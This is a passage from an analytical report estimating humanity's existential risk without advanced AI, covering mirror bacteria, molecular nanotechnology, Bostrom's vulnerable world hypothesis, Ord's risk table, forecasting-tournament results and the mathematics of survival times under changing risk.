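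They start from the fact that living things recognise each other by shape. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and a mirror molecule fits them as poorly as a right hand fits a left glove. Ornes (2026), in MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that Timothy Hand, an immunologist who signed the warning, was not worried at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at what has to happen before the body makes most antibodies. Its cells must notice the invader, swallow it, cut up its proteins and show the pieces to other cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies.

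Some people are born with a defect in one of these steps. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, discuss two such disorders, in which 40 per cent or more of patients die despite aggressive treatment. They expect mirror bacteria to evade more of the immune system than either defect disables, though they concede that the comparison is imperfect. Cooper also signed the warning, and Sweere works for a fund set up to address the risk, so their account is well informed but comes from one side of the dispute.

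Outside the body, mirror bacteria would escape the viruses that kill most ordinary bacteria, because a mirror cell could not read a virus's genes. Microscopic grazers might swallow mirror bacteria but fail to digest them. But most food in nature would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, so they would have to live largely on simpler molecules that have no handedness, and would probably grow slowly. They would spread only where they multiplied faster than they died.

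### Who disagrees, and about what

A presentation at the National Academies reduced the case for concern to the suppositions that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognise it. Critics have disputed both. According to AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, the chemist David Perrin thought the Science article exaggerated the danger and said too little about the immune system's other responses and the drugs that might work. Some ordinary bacteria have coats containing mirror amino acids, and a vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* concludes from this that mammals would not be completely defenceless, though relying on that kind of response for survival would not be ideal.

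A modelling study reported in Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* goes further and suggests that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. The main obstacle for mirror cells is food, according to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, but other researchers think the study may underestimate the danger. Adamala and colleagues had already considered the food problem and judged that many environments, including the inside of a host, contain enough nutrients that have no handedness. The disagreement is about quantities, and experiments could narrow it without anyone making a mirror organism. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, so that the bacteria face the same problem in reverse.

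If mirror bacteria could thrive outdoors, several reasons to expect some people to survive a disease would no longer apply. An ordinary pathogen has to keep spreading to new hosts, and may not reach people on remote islands. A bacterium that lived in soil and water would go on infecting people indefinitely, and would also infect crops and livestock. Some people might survive with filtered air and protected food, but it's hard to say for how long.

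The warning gives no probability, so any figure is a guess. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that mirror bacteria become feasible within 30 years, a one-in-ten chance that somebody then makes them, a one-in-five chance that they get out and thrive, and a one-in-four chance that this proves existential. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 0.25 per cent, a quarter of a 1 per cent budget. Someone persuaded by the modelling study might put the chance of thriving at 1 in 1,000, which would lower the risk to about 1 in 80,000. The synthetic biologist Andy Ellington seems closer to this view, since he told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

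### When mirror bacteria could arrive

Adamala and colleagues put the ability to make mirror life at least a decade away, and two of the signatories, writing in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Estimates of the cost differ partly because they cover different timescales. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that doing it within a decade would require an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years and cost almost 3.8 billion dollars. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives about half a billion dollars, but over 10 to 30 years. A slower programme could wait for other people's research to make the work cheaper.

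Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Katarzyna Adamala thinks the remaining obstacles are known, though she doesn't claim that anyone could make a mirror organism now. "I can draw you a list of things that need to happen," she said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

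Any such list includes a working cell of ordinary handedness assembled from non-living parts. In July 2026 Adamala's laboratory announced cells, built from dozens of ingredients, that feed, grow and reproduce, as Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in The New York Times. The cells divide for only a few generations, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, and Adamala hesitates to call them alive. They contain no mirror-image molecules, and the same research could lead to useful medicines. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) found that synthetic cells do not generally bring new categories of risk. Peter Carr, who co-chaired the committee behind it, singled out mirror life as the possible exception in an interview with Frueh (2026), *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells*.

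### What scientific bodies and governments have done

The warning has had more effect than most warnings. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders said they would not fund work leading to it. On 9 March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* described the risks as "extraordinarily high" and called for a global forum to define limits well before the technology becomes feasible.

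There is no binding worldwide ban on creating mirror organisms. The strongest government action so far is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which bars federal money for creating them in a footnote to a wider ban on making biological agents more dangerous. Scientists who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not stop companies from funding such work themselves, although it calls for officials to explore rules for private research.

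### Molecular nanotechnology

Worries about a man-made organism that outgrows everything else are older than the debate on mirror bacteria. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. To make useful amounts of anything, assemblers would first have to make more assemblers. Drexler calculated that if each assembler could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, one would become 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. With unlimited raw materials, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days. The fear that such machines might escape and consume all living matter became known as "grey goo".

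Real replicators would run short of energy and materials long before that, and would give off heat. In 2000 Robert Freitas estimated that replicators spreading slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees would take roughly 20 months to consume the biosphere. That would leave time to notice them, but perhaps not to stop them. In 2004 Drexler himself and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody needs free-roaming replicators, because a factory with its machinery fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient. They were more concerned that such factories could make new weapons quickly and cheaply.

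Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey of conference attendees, the source of the 2 per cent figure for engineered pandemics, were also more concerned about nanotechnology weapons than accidents. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from nanotechnology weapons, the same as from superintelligent AI, and 0.5 per cent from nanotechnology accidents.

Little has happened since to support so high an estimate. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley had argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler replied, correctly, that living cells already build precise structures by guiding molecules into place, but nobody is known to have built anything like his assembler. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2013 a team in Manchester made a molecular machine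 that joined amino acids in a set order, but it took about 12 hours to form each bond, while a living cell forms many each second.

The two-part estimate can be used to update the survey. If the respondents thought advanced nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2100, their 5 per cent implies a 10 per cent chance of extinction if it arrives. Someone who accepts that 10 per cent, but now gives the technology only a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2100, should put the risk at 1 per cent. The even chance is an assumption, because nobody asked the respondents about the date, and 1 per cent may still be much too high.

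### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that bring both benefit and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has invented many technologies, none of them black balls so far, and cannot uninvent them.

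The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome destruction. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He describes four ways in which it could be true:

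| Bostrom's name | The danger | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Small groups can cause mass destruction | An atomic bomb made from everyday materials | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | A nuclear arms race in which neither side can hide its weapons | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | A climate far more sensitive to emissions | Global governance |
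| Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden flaw that nobody expects | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into a different kind of matter | Caution before the first attempt |

Mirror bacteria might have belonged in the last row of the table if nobody had examined the risk, and they will move to the first row if the techniques for making them become cheap.

For that first row, Bostrom describes policing so thorough that everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would sort the recordings and pass suspicious ones to human officers. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, and acknowledges that it could be badly abused. Ord counts permanent totalitarian rule as an existential catastrophe, so a 1 per cent chance of the system leading to it would use up a 1 per cent risk budget. Sorting the recordings would also require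 fairly capable AI, which exists in the frozen world but not in the simple-tools world.

The hypothesis does not give a number of years. Bostrom also counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Such events would be global catastrophes, but most would not be existential.

### Whether a clean record is reassuring

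Suppose every potentially dangerous invention has the same chance of being a black ball. After 100 draws without a black ball, the one-in-ten test used earlier for natural hazards rules out only chances above 2.3 per cent per draw. At 2.3 per cent, another 100 draws would have a 90 per cent chance of including a black ball, so the record does not rule out a dangerous future.

A calculation that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives a single forecast. It assumes that, before the first draw, every possible chance of a safe draw from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After n safe draws, the chance that the next m are also safe is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of getting safely through as many draws again is therefore about one half, however long the record. Gott's argument gave humanity the same even odds of lasting as long again, and both leave out what people know. Laplace's calculation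 gives the first invention ever made an even chance of being a black ball, which is absurdly gloomy. The forecast depends mostly on this starting assumption. Someone who started with as much confidence as 1,000 safe draws would justify, and then saw 100 more, would put the chance of getting safely through the next 100 at about 92 per cent instead of one half.

The draws also differ in how dangerous they could be. Neither the plough nor the steam engine could have killed everyone within a few years of its invention, so they are poor evidence about biotechnology. If only ten inventions have been powerful enough to count, the test cannot rule out any risk below 21 per cent per draw. The clean record is slightly reassuring about inventions like past ones, but it provides very little evidence about more powerful ones.

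The history of mirror life gives some evidence of how well scientists notice such dangers. Chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the risk in 1992, but hardly anyone followed it up. Early enthusiasts expected mirror organisms to be safe because they would not interact with other life, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia and recommended mirror bacteria to the US National Science Foundation as an exciting project. One of them, John Glass, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. Scientists took about 30 years to study the danger thoroughly, but they still did so at least a decade before the technology was expected. The same delay might have been fatal with a technology that developed faster or that fewer people could understand.

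### How much later without AI

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that AI more capable than today's could considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror bacteria, according to The Straits Times. How much longer the work would take without such AI depends on how much of it AI could speed up. If a programme would take 20 years without such AI, and half of that is laboratory work that AI cannot speed up, it would still take ten years even if AI did the rest instantly. If laboratory work is only a tenth, it would take two years.

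The estimate that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away dates from 2024, when AI was doing much less research than it does now, so it is probably a fair starting point for a world without advanced AI. If AI stayed at today's level, scientists could still use current systems and might create mirror bacteria somewhat sooner. The lack of advanced AI could delay molecular nanotechnology more, because the field has made little progress towards Drexler's goal in 40 years and may need far more design work than people are willing to pay for. Without advanced AI, it might take a century or never come. Unforeseen technologies would presumably arrive more slowly as well, but nobody can estimate by how much.

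### Whether researchers can agree not to build something

Scientists have sometimes held back risky research, but seldom for long. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results that pointed towards an atomic bomb, but a French team published anyway. In 1974 geneticists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting, often cited as a model of self-government, was "incredibly messy and human" and did not begin to set guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, although scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to try.

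Mirror bacteria are an easier case than most because nobody has made any and they seem to offer little that other methods cannot. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, already existed when experts began to warn about them, and they gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). But in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) list reasons why someone might still try to make mirror life, such as not believing it is dangerous or mistakenly hoping for a weapon they could control. They want the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to seek an understanding with China early.

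Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Adamala would stop before making mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the cell parts that make proteins, because once they exist, anyone who decides to make mirror bacteria would have fairly little work left. Zhu wants to develop them because they could make useful drugs more efficiently.

An agreement not to build something has to last for as long as people are able to build it, so it turns a transition risk into a state risk. Suppose that, once mirror bacteria are feasible, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody makes and releases them, and a 10 per cent chance that the release causes an existential catastrophe. The risk is then 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as in the worked example for nuclear war, and it would use up a 1 per cent risk budget in a century. If many more laboratories could afford to attempt the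 work, the same agreement would give humanity much less time.

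## What the risks add up to: overall estimates without AI

Few people have estimated every source of background risk on the same scale, which is necessary for adding the risks up. The best-known set of estimates is a table in Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives his personal estimates of the chance that each source will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. Without AI, his figures combine to a median survival time of about 760 years. The main surveys give anything from 400 to 60,000 years, partly because people disagree and partly because there is no clean way to remove AI from a survey's results.

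### Ord's table with AI removed

Aird (2020) lists all of Ord's figures in a database of published estimates of existential risk. The last column below shows the median survival time each figure would imply if that risk were the only one and its rate never changed.

| Source | Ord's estimate for 100 years | Median survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 69 million |
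| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 690,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 69 billion |
| *All natural risks* | *1 in 10,000* | *690,000* |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 69,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 69,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 69,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 690,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 2,000 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 660 |
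| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 2,000 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 3,400 |
| *All anthropogenic risks* | *1 in 6* | *380* |
| *Total* | *1 in 6* | *380* |

The chance of avoiding every catastrophe is roughly the product of the chances of avoiding each one. Leaving out AI, that is

0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.999³ × (29/30)² × 0.98 ≈ 0.913

where the first two terms are for natural risks and natural pandemics. The remaining risk is about 8.7 per cent a century. At that rate the median is about 760 years, a 1 per cent budget lasts 11 years and a 10 per cent budget lasts about 115. Starting from Ord's total of 1 in 6 and dividing out the AI row gives 7.4 per cent and about 900 years instead. Ord rounded his figures, so the difference means little.

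Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and "other" risks make up more than 96 per cent of the non-AI total in Ord's estimates. Without them, the total would be 0.32 per cent a century, the median survival time would be nearly 22,000 years, and a 1 per cent risk budget would last more than 300 years. Ord's short survival time therefore comes almost entirely from the dangers with the weakest evidence. He can at least break his nuclear war figure into a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale war within the century and a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, but nobody can do this for risks that are still unforeseen.

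According to Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the "other" row covers dystopian futures, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Aird found the estimates for this row and the unforeseen row surprisingly high, at 20 and 33 times the risk from nuclear war. But the unforeseen row should not be zero, since mirror bacteria would probably have belonged in it when Ord published his book.

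Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the estimates in all three large rows were three times too high, the median would be about 2,150 years, and if they were three times too low, it would be about 250. Aird thought that even a factor of three implied too much confidence for this subject. Ord's figures also assume that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risks. He thinks the total risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual. If that also holds without AI, the median falls to roughly 380 years.

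In an interview, Ord gave about even odds that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, so the other rows in his table average over futures with and without it. Deleting the AI row therefore doesn't quite give a forecast for a world without advanced AI. For instance, some of the risk from engineered pandemics may depend on AI that helps people design them. If half the risk in the three large rows disappeared along with advanced AI, the median would be nearly 1,500 years. But advanced AI might also have protected people from some of these dangers, and losing that protection would shorten the median.

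### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table is one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out what a larger group, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, would think after debating the risks. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their figures over four stages. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

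The organisers could not reward people for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the most accurate of these predictions earned rewards. The organisers gave further prizes for well-argued reasons. These incentives encourage people to think hard, but reciprocal scoring rewards knowing what others believe, which may not be the same as knowing what will happen.

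The table gives the median chances of extinction by 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), and the AI figures from an overview by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The nuclear weapons figures come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures from Williams.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts on that cause | Superforecasters |
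|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

Experts and superforecasters differ sixfold on the total risk of extinction and more than eightyfold on the risk from pathogens. They are much closer on the chance of a global catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, with medians of 20 per cent for the experts and 9 per cent for the superforecasters. For a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons, the medians were 8 and 4 per cent. Dividing each group's median for nuclear extinction by its median for nuclear catastrophe implies, roughly, that the experts think 1 in 15 such catastrophes would end in extinction and the superforecasters 1 in 54. The groups disagree more about whether humanity would survive a catastrophe than about whether one will happen. For nuclear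 weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute suspects that this is because they disagree about nuclear winter.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap and that neither side materially changed the other's views, even with money on offer for the best arguments. They find this less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when any embarrassing result is decades away.

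The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end. Only 13 nuclear specialists estimated the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons, and the expert figure for pathogens is the median answer of just seven people. Williams says they do not represent the field. The superforecasters' medians come from 77 to 88 people, but their record of success is on questions about the next year or two.

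### Why AI cannot simply be subtracted

The obvious way to estimate the background risk from the tournament's forecasts is to assume that AI risk is independent of the other risks, then divide the chance of avoiding extinction from all causes by the chance of avoiding extinction from AI. For the experts, this gives 0.94/0.97, or a 96.9 per cent chance of avoiding extinction from everything else. The risk is therefore about 3.1 per cent over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, which gives a median survival time of about 1,700 years. For the superforecasters, the same calculation is 0.99/0.9962, which gives a risk of 0.62 per cent and a median of about 8,700 years.

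Another method is to combine the risks from separate causes instead of using the totals. For the experts, pathogens and nuclear weapons together come to about 1.6 per cent, and the median doubles to 3,500 years. The superforecasters' figures, including 0.0043 per cent for natural hazards other than disease, come to 0.09 per cent. Their median is then about 60,000 years, seven times as long as the first method gives for the same people in the same tournament.

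The methods disagree because medians don't add up as individual forecasts do. If three forecasters each give a different cause a 3 per cent chance and the other two causes zero, the median for every cause is zero, because two of the three forecasters gave it zero, but the median for the total is 3 per cent. Removing AI properly would require subtracting each person's AI forecast from that person's total and then taking the median of the results. The published medians do not allow this. A further problem with the experts' figures is that different specialists supplied them for different causes.

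The total may also include dangers that the tournament never asked about separately. The organisers asked for the total as its own question, and superforecasters' estimates for the named causes, including AI, add up to less than half of their 1 per cent total. If the rest reflects unforeseen dangers, as in Ord's table, then 8,700 years is the better estimate of what superforecasters believe, but if it is mostly an effect of taking medians, 60,000 years is closer. Probably both are at work, so the best figure for superforecasters is somewhere in the tens of thousands of years or a little below.

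These conversions also spread the risk evenly from 2023 to 2100, whereas the superforecasters put less of it in the early years. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 0.01 per cent by 2030 and 0.3 per cent by 2050, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. A 1 per cent budget would therefore be used up more slowly at first than an even rate suggests.

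### An earlier survey and some much lower estimates

The highest overall survey estimate is also the oldest. Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for the risk of extinction before 2100. Aird also lists medians of 4 per cent for all wars and 1 per cent for nuclear wars. Dividing out the respondents' 5 per cent for superintelligent AI leaves a total risk of 14.7 per cent over 92 years, or a median survival time of 400 years. If their 5 per cent for nanotechnology weapons is also divided out, the median survival time rises to about 590 years.

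| Estimate, without AI | Risk over the period | Median survival time | Years to use up a 1 per cent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 14.7% by 2100 | 400 | 6 |
| Ord, 2020 | 8.7% by 2120 | 760 | 11 |
| Tournament experts, total without AI | 3.1% by 2100 | 1,700 | 25 |
| Tournament experts, separate causes | 1.6% by 2100 | 3,500 | 50 |
| Superforecasters, total without AI | 0.62% by 2100 | 8,700 | 126 |
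| Superforecasters, separate causes | 0.09% by 2100 | 60,000 | 870 |

Only Ord's row is an estimate of existential risk. The others are for extinction, which excludes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, so the corresponding times to an existential catastrophe would be shorter. Some of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters could come from outcomes the superforecasters were never asked to consider.

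The rows are not independent either. Aird warns that many of the people who publish such estimates had probably seen each other's, and the tournament's question materials quoted earlier estimates of the risk from AI. Opinion among people who worry about these dangers also varies more than the table suggests. Around the time Ord's book came out, MacAskill put all existential risk this century, AI included, at about 1 per cent, which would mean a median of at least 5,500 years.

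Some estimates are many orders of magnitude lower. One critic of Ord's figures puts the yearly chance of extinction at about 6 in a trillion for nuclear war, 3 in 100 trillion for supervolcanoes, and 2 in 100 trillion for asteroids and comets. The critic's starting estimate for wars in general, before any more specific evidence, is 6 in 100 trillion, and the figure for terrorist attacks is less than 1 in 100 trillion. Together, these risks give a median survival time of more than 100 billion years, about eight times the age of the universe.

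The same critic argues that even human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species could evolve. The critic assumes that this would take 132 million years on average and that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1,000/132), or about 1 in 2,000. This is an interesting argument about what matters in the long run, but this report is about how long humanity has, and human extinction would end that time even if another intelligent species evolved later.

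Figures like 6 in a trillion depend on the model behind them being right. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the yearly risk would then be 1 in 100,000. That possibility alone adds 10 in a trillion, more than the whole original estimate. Climate scientists still disagree so much about soot that it is hard to be that sure of any model of nuclear war and famine. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal accepts that data on smaller disasters can inform such estimates but thinks they are mostly unreliable for the extreme events that matter. The very low estimates also leave out accidental engineered pandemics and future inventions, which account for most of the risk in Ord's table.

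On the other hand, there is a statistical reason to suspect that a table like Ord's is too gloomy. Suppose ten dangers each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent, and a careful person overestimates five of them tenfold and underestimates the other five tenfold. The true total is about 1 per cent, but the estimates add up to about 5 per cent. The errors don't cancel, because a tenfold overestimate adds far more to the sum than a tenfold underestimate takes away. The largest entries in the table are the most likely to be overestimates. How much to discount them depends on how large the errors usually are, and there is no record of past existential catastrophes to check the estimates against.

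### How far to trust the forecasters

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Experts answering questions in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, however, they were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

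The worst errors were about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent. Both groups were also too optimistic about clean technology, and expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually removed. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the forecasts about AI, but a weaker reason to distrust those about war and disease.

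The questions resolved so far provide no evidence about whose long-range forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about extinction, so neither the optimists nor the pessimists have the better record. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts did tend to give lower risks. That might be a sign of good judgement, or it might show only that superforecasters know one another's opinions well, since they outscored the experts at predicting what other superforecasters would say.

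Individual estimates also varied enormously around the medians. Among participants who gave a figure above zero for extinction from any cause, including AI, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about 1 in 8 million a year to nearly 1 in 100 a year. Those rates correspond to median survival times of 5.5 million years and 80 years. Five superforecasters answered exactly zero, though nobody can know that there is no risk. Participants who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, so the estimates probably partly reflect a general outlook rather than knowledge of particular hazards.

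People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. In a parallel survey of the public, the median chance of extinction fell from 5 per cent to about 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. One of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement, thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a tenth of that effect would be much larger than the differences in the table above.

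Aggregate forecasts are useful mainly as a measure of how widely informed people disagree. The experts and superforecasters remain far apart, the Oxford survey is 18 years old, and the public forecasting site Metaculus has produced figures that are hard to reconcile. One of its questions gave a 0.3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, while a series of others implied a 4 to 12 per cent chance that at least 95 per cent of people would die. Forecasters on such sites also have little to gain from a careful answer, because nobody would be left to score them after an extinction. These are reasons to ignore the aggregates, but people who do so still have to use some number, and they usually use their own, which has no better record.

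None of these forecasts is for a world without advanced AI. Williams explains that participants took everything into account in their estimates, including the policies and inventions they expected. Some of the nuclear forecasters listed the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk as an uncertainty, and Williams suggests that the experts' high figure for pathogens may include cases in which an AI releases one. Removing the AI row therefore does not turn the remaining figures into estimates for a world without AI, and the same is true of Ord's table.

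The distortion is probably small for the next few years, at least in superforecasters' forecasts for war and disease, because their median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 was only 1 per cent. But most participants expected AGI to exist by 2100. A survey could answer the question directly, and without much difficulty, by asking people to estimate the other risks on the assumption that nobody ever builds advanced AI.

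### When the rate itself is uncertain

When it is unclear which estimate to believe, averaging the rates of risk and converting the result into years works over short periods but is too pessimistic over long ones. In the first section's example, the risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent a century. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 35 per cent at the higher rate and 99 per cent at the lower, which gives an overall chance of 67 per cent. At the average rate of 5.05 per cent a century, the chance would be only 60 per cent.

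The general rule is to average the chances of survival, and not the rates:

S(t) = average of e^(−ht) over the possible values of h

The overall chance of survival is never lower than the chance at the average rate, because once a rate is high enough to make survival nearly impossible, raising it further barely lowers the overall chance. In the same example, humanity has a 45 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years, while the average rate would imply about half of 1 per cent. The median survival time is about 3,300 years, compared with 1,300 at the average rate.

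Survival would also be a reason to lower the estimate of risk. If humanity were still here after 1,000 years, the probability that it had been living in the safer world all along would have risen from 50 to 74 per cent. The expected risk for the following century would fall from 5.05 to about 2.7 per cent because people had learned more about their world. The true rate would not have changed, though the lower figure might make it look as if the world had become safer.

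The same method can combine the estimates in this section. With equal weight on Ord's figures and on the tournament's two totals without AI, a 1 per cent budget lasts about 22 years and the median survival time is about 1,900 years. Adding the Oxford survey and a near-zero estimate shortens the budget to 16 years and raises the median only slightly, to about 2,000 years. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend much on them. The pessimistic estimates again determine how soon a small budget runs out, while nearly all the chance of lasting 10,000 years comes from the superforecasters' figure and the near-zero one. Whether a 20-year delay is safe and whether humanity will outlast its present civilisation therefore depend on different disagreements among the estimates.

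## Whether the risk would rise, fall or stay level over the centuries

Converting a forecast into a median survival time usually means assuming that the yearly risk never changes. This assumption introduces little error over a few decades, but whether the risk rises or falls matters more than its present size over centuries.

The table starts from a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and shows the results of different assumptions about how that risk changes over time. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change made the figure popular, and it is slightly above Ord's total without AI. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks Stern exaggerated the risk at least tenfold, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*.

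| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1 per cent | Years to use up a 1 per cent budget | Median survival time | Chance of never suffering a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 per cent of itself each year | 9.6 | 210 | 0 |
| Stays level | 10 | 690 | 0 |
| Falls by 0.1 per cent of itself each year | 10 | 1,200 | 37% |
| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 | 10.6 | 102,000 | 0 |
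| Falls by 1 per cent of itself each year | 10.6 | none | 90% |

If the risk starts at h and shrinks by a fraction d each year, the cumulative hazard over all time is h/d. In the last row that is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, so the risk of a catastrophe over the whole future is just under 10 per cent. In the fourth row the risk also falls towards zero, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

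Total risk cannot fall below the risk from natural hazards, whatever path human-made risk takes. If human-made risk follows the last row while natural risk stays at its upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, the median time to an existential catastrophe is about 52,000 years.

The budget column hardly changes, so anyone planning a delay of 10 or 20 years can largely ignore whether the risk would rise, fall or stay level over the centuries. But how long humanity can expect to survive depends almost entirely on that path. At a constant rate, removing all existential risk for a century would give humanity only one extra century on average, because the risk would then return to its previous level.

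### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science, gaining the power to destroy themselves, and then either learning restraint or perishing. He called this stage the time of perils. The phrase now refers to the hypothesis that existential risk is high today but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. The philosopher Derek Parfit and, later, Ord stressed how much would depend on the next few centuries if this were true.

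Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calculates the chance of surviving a dangerous period of N centuries, with a risk r in each, as (1 − r)^N. Ord's figures without AI imply a risk of 8.7 per cent a century. At that rate, humanity has an 83 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, 63 per cent for five, 40 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for fifty. If the risk dropped to 0.1 per cent a century after 500 years, the median survival time would be about 24,000 years. If it dropped after 1,000 years, the median would be only 760 years, because the cumulative chance of catastrophe would pass one half before the risk dropped.

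Thorstad objects that people assert that the risk will fall but don't argue for it. Those who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will presumably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising. He examines three reasons to expect otherwise and finds none convincing.

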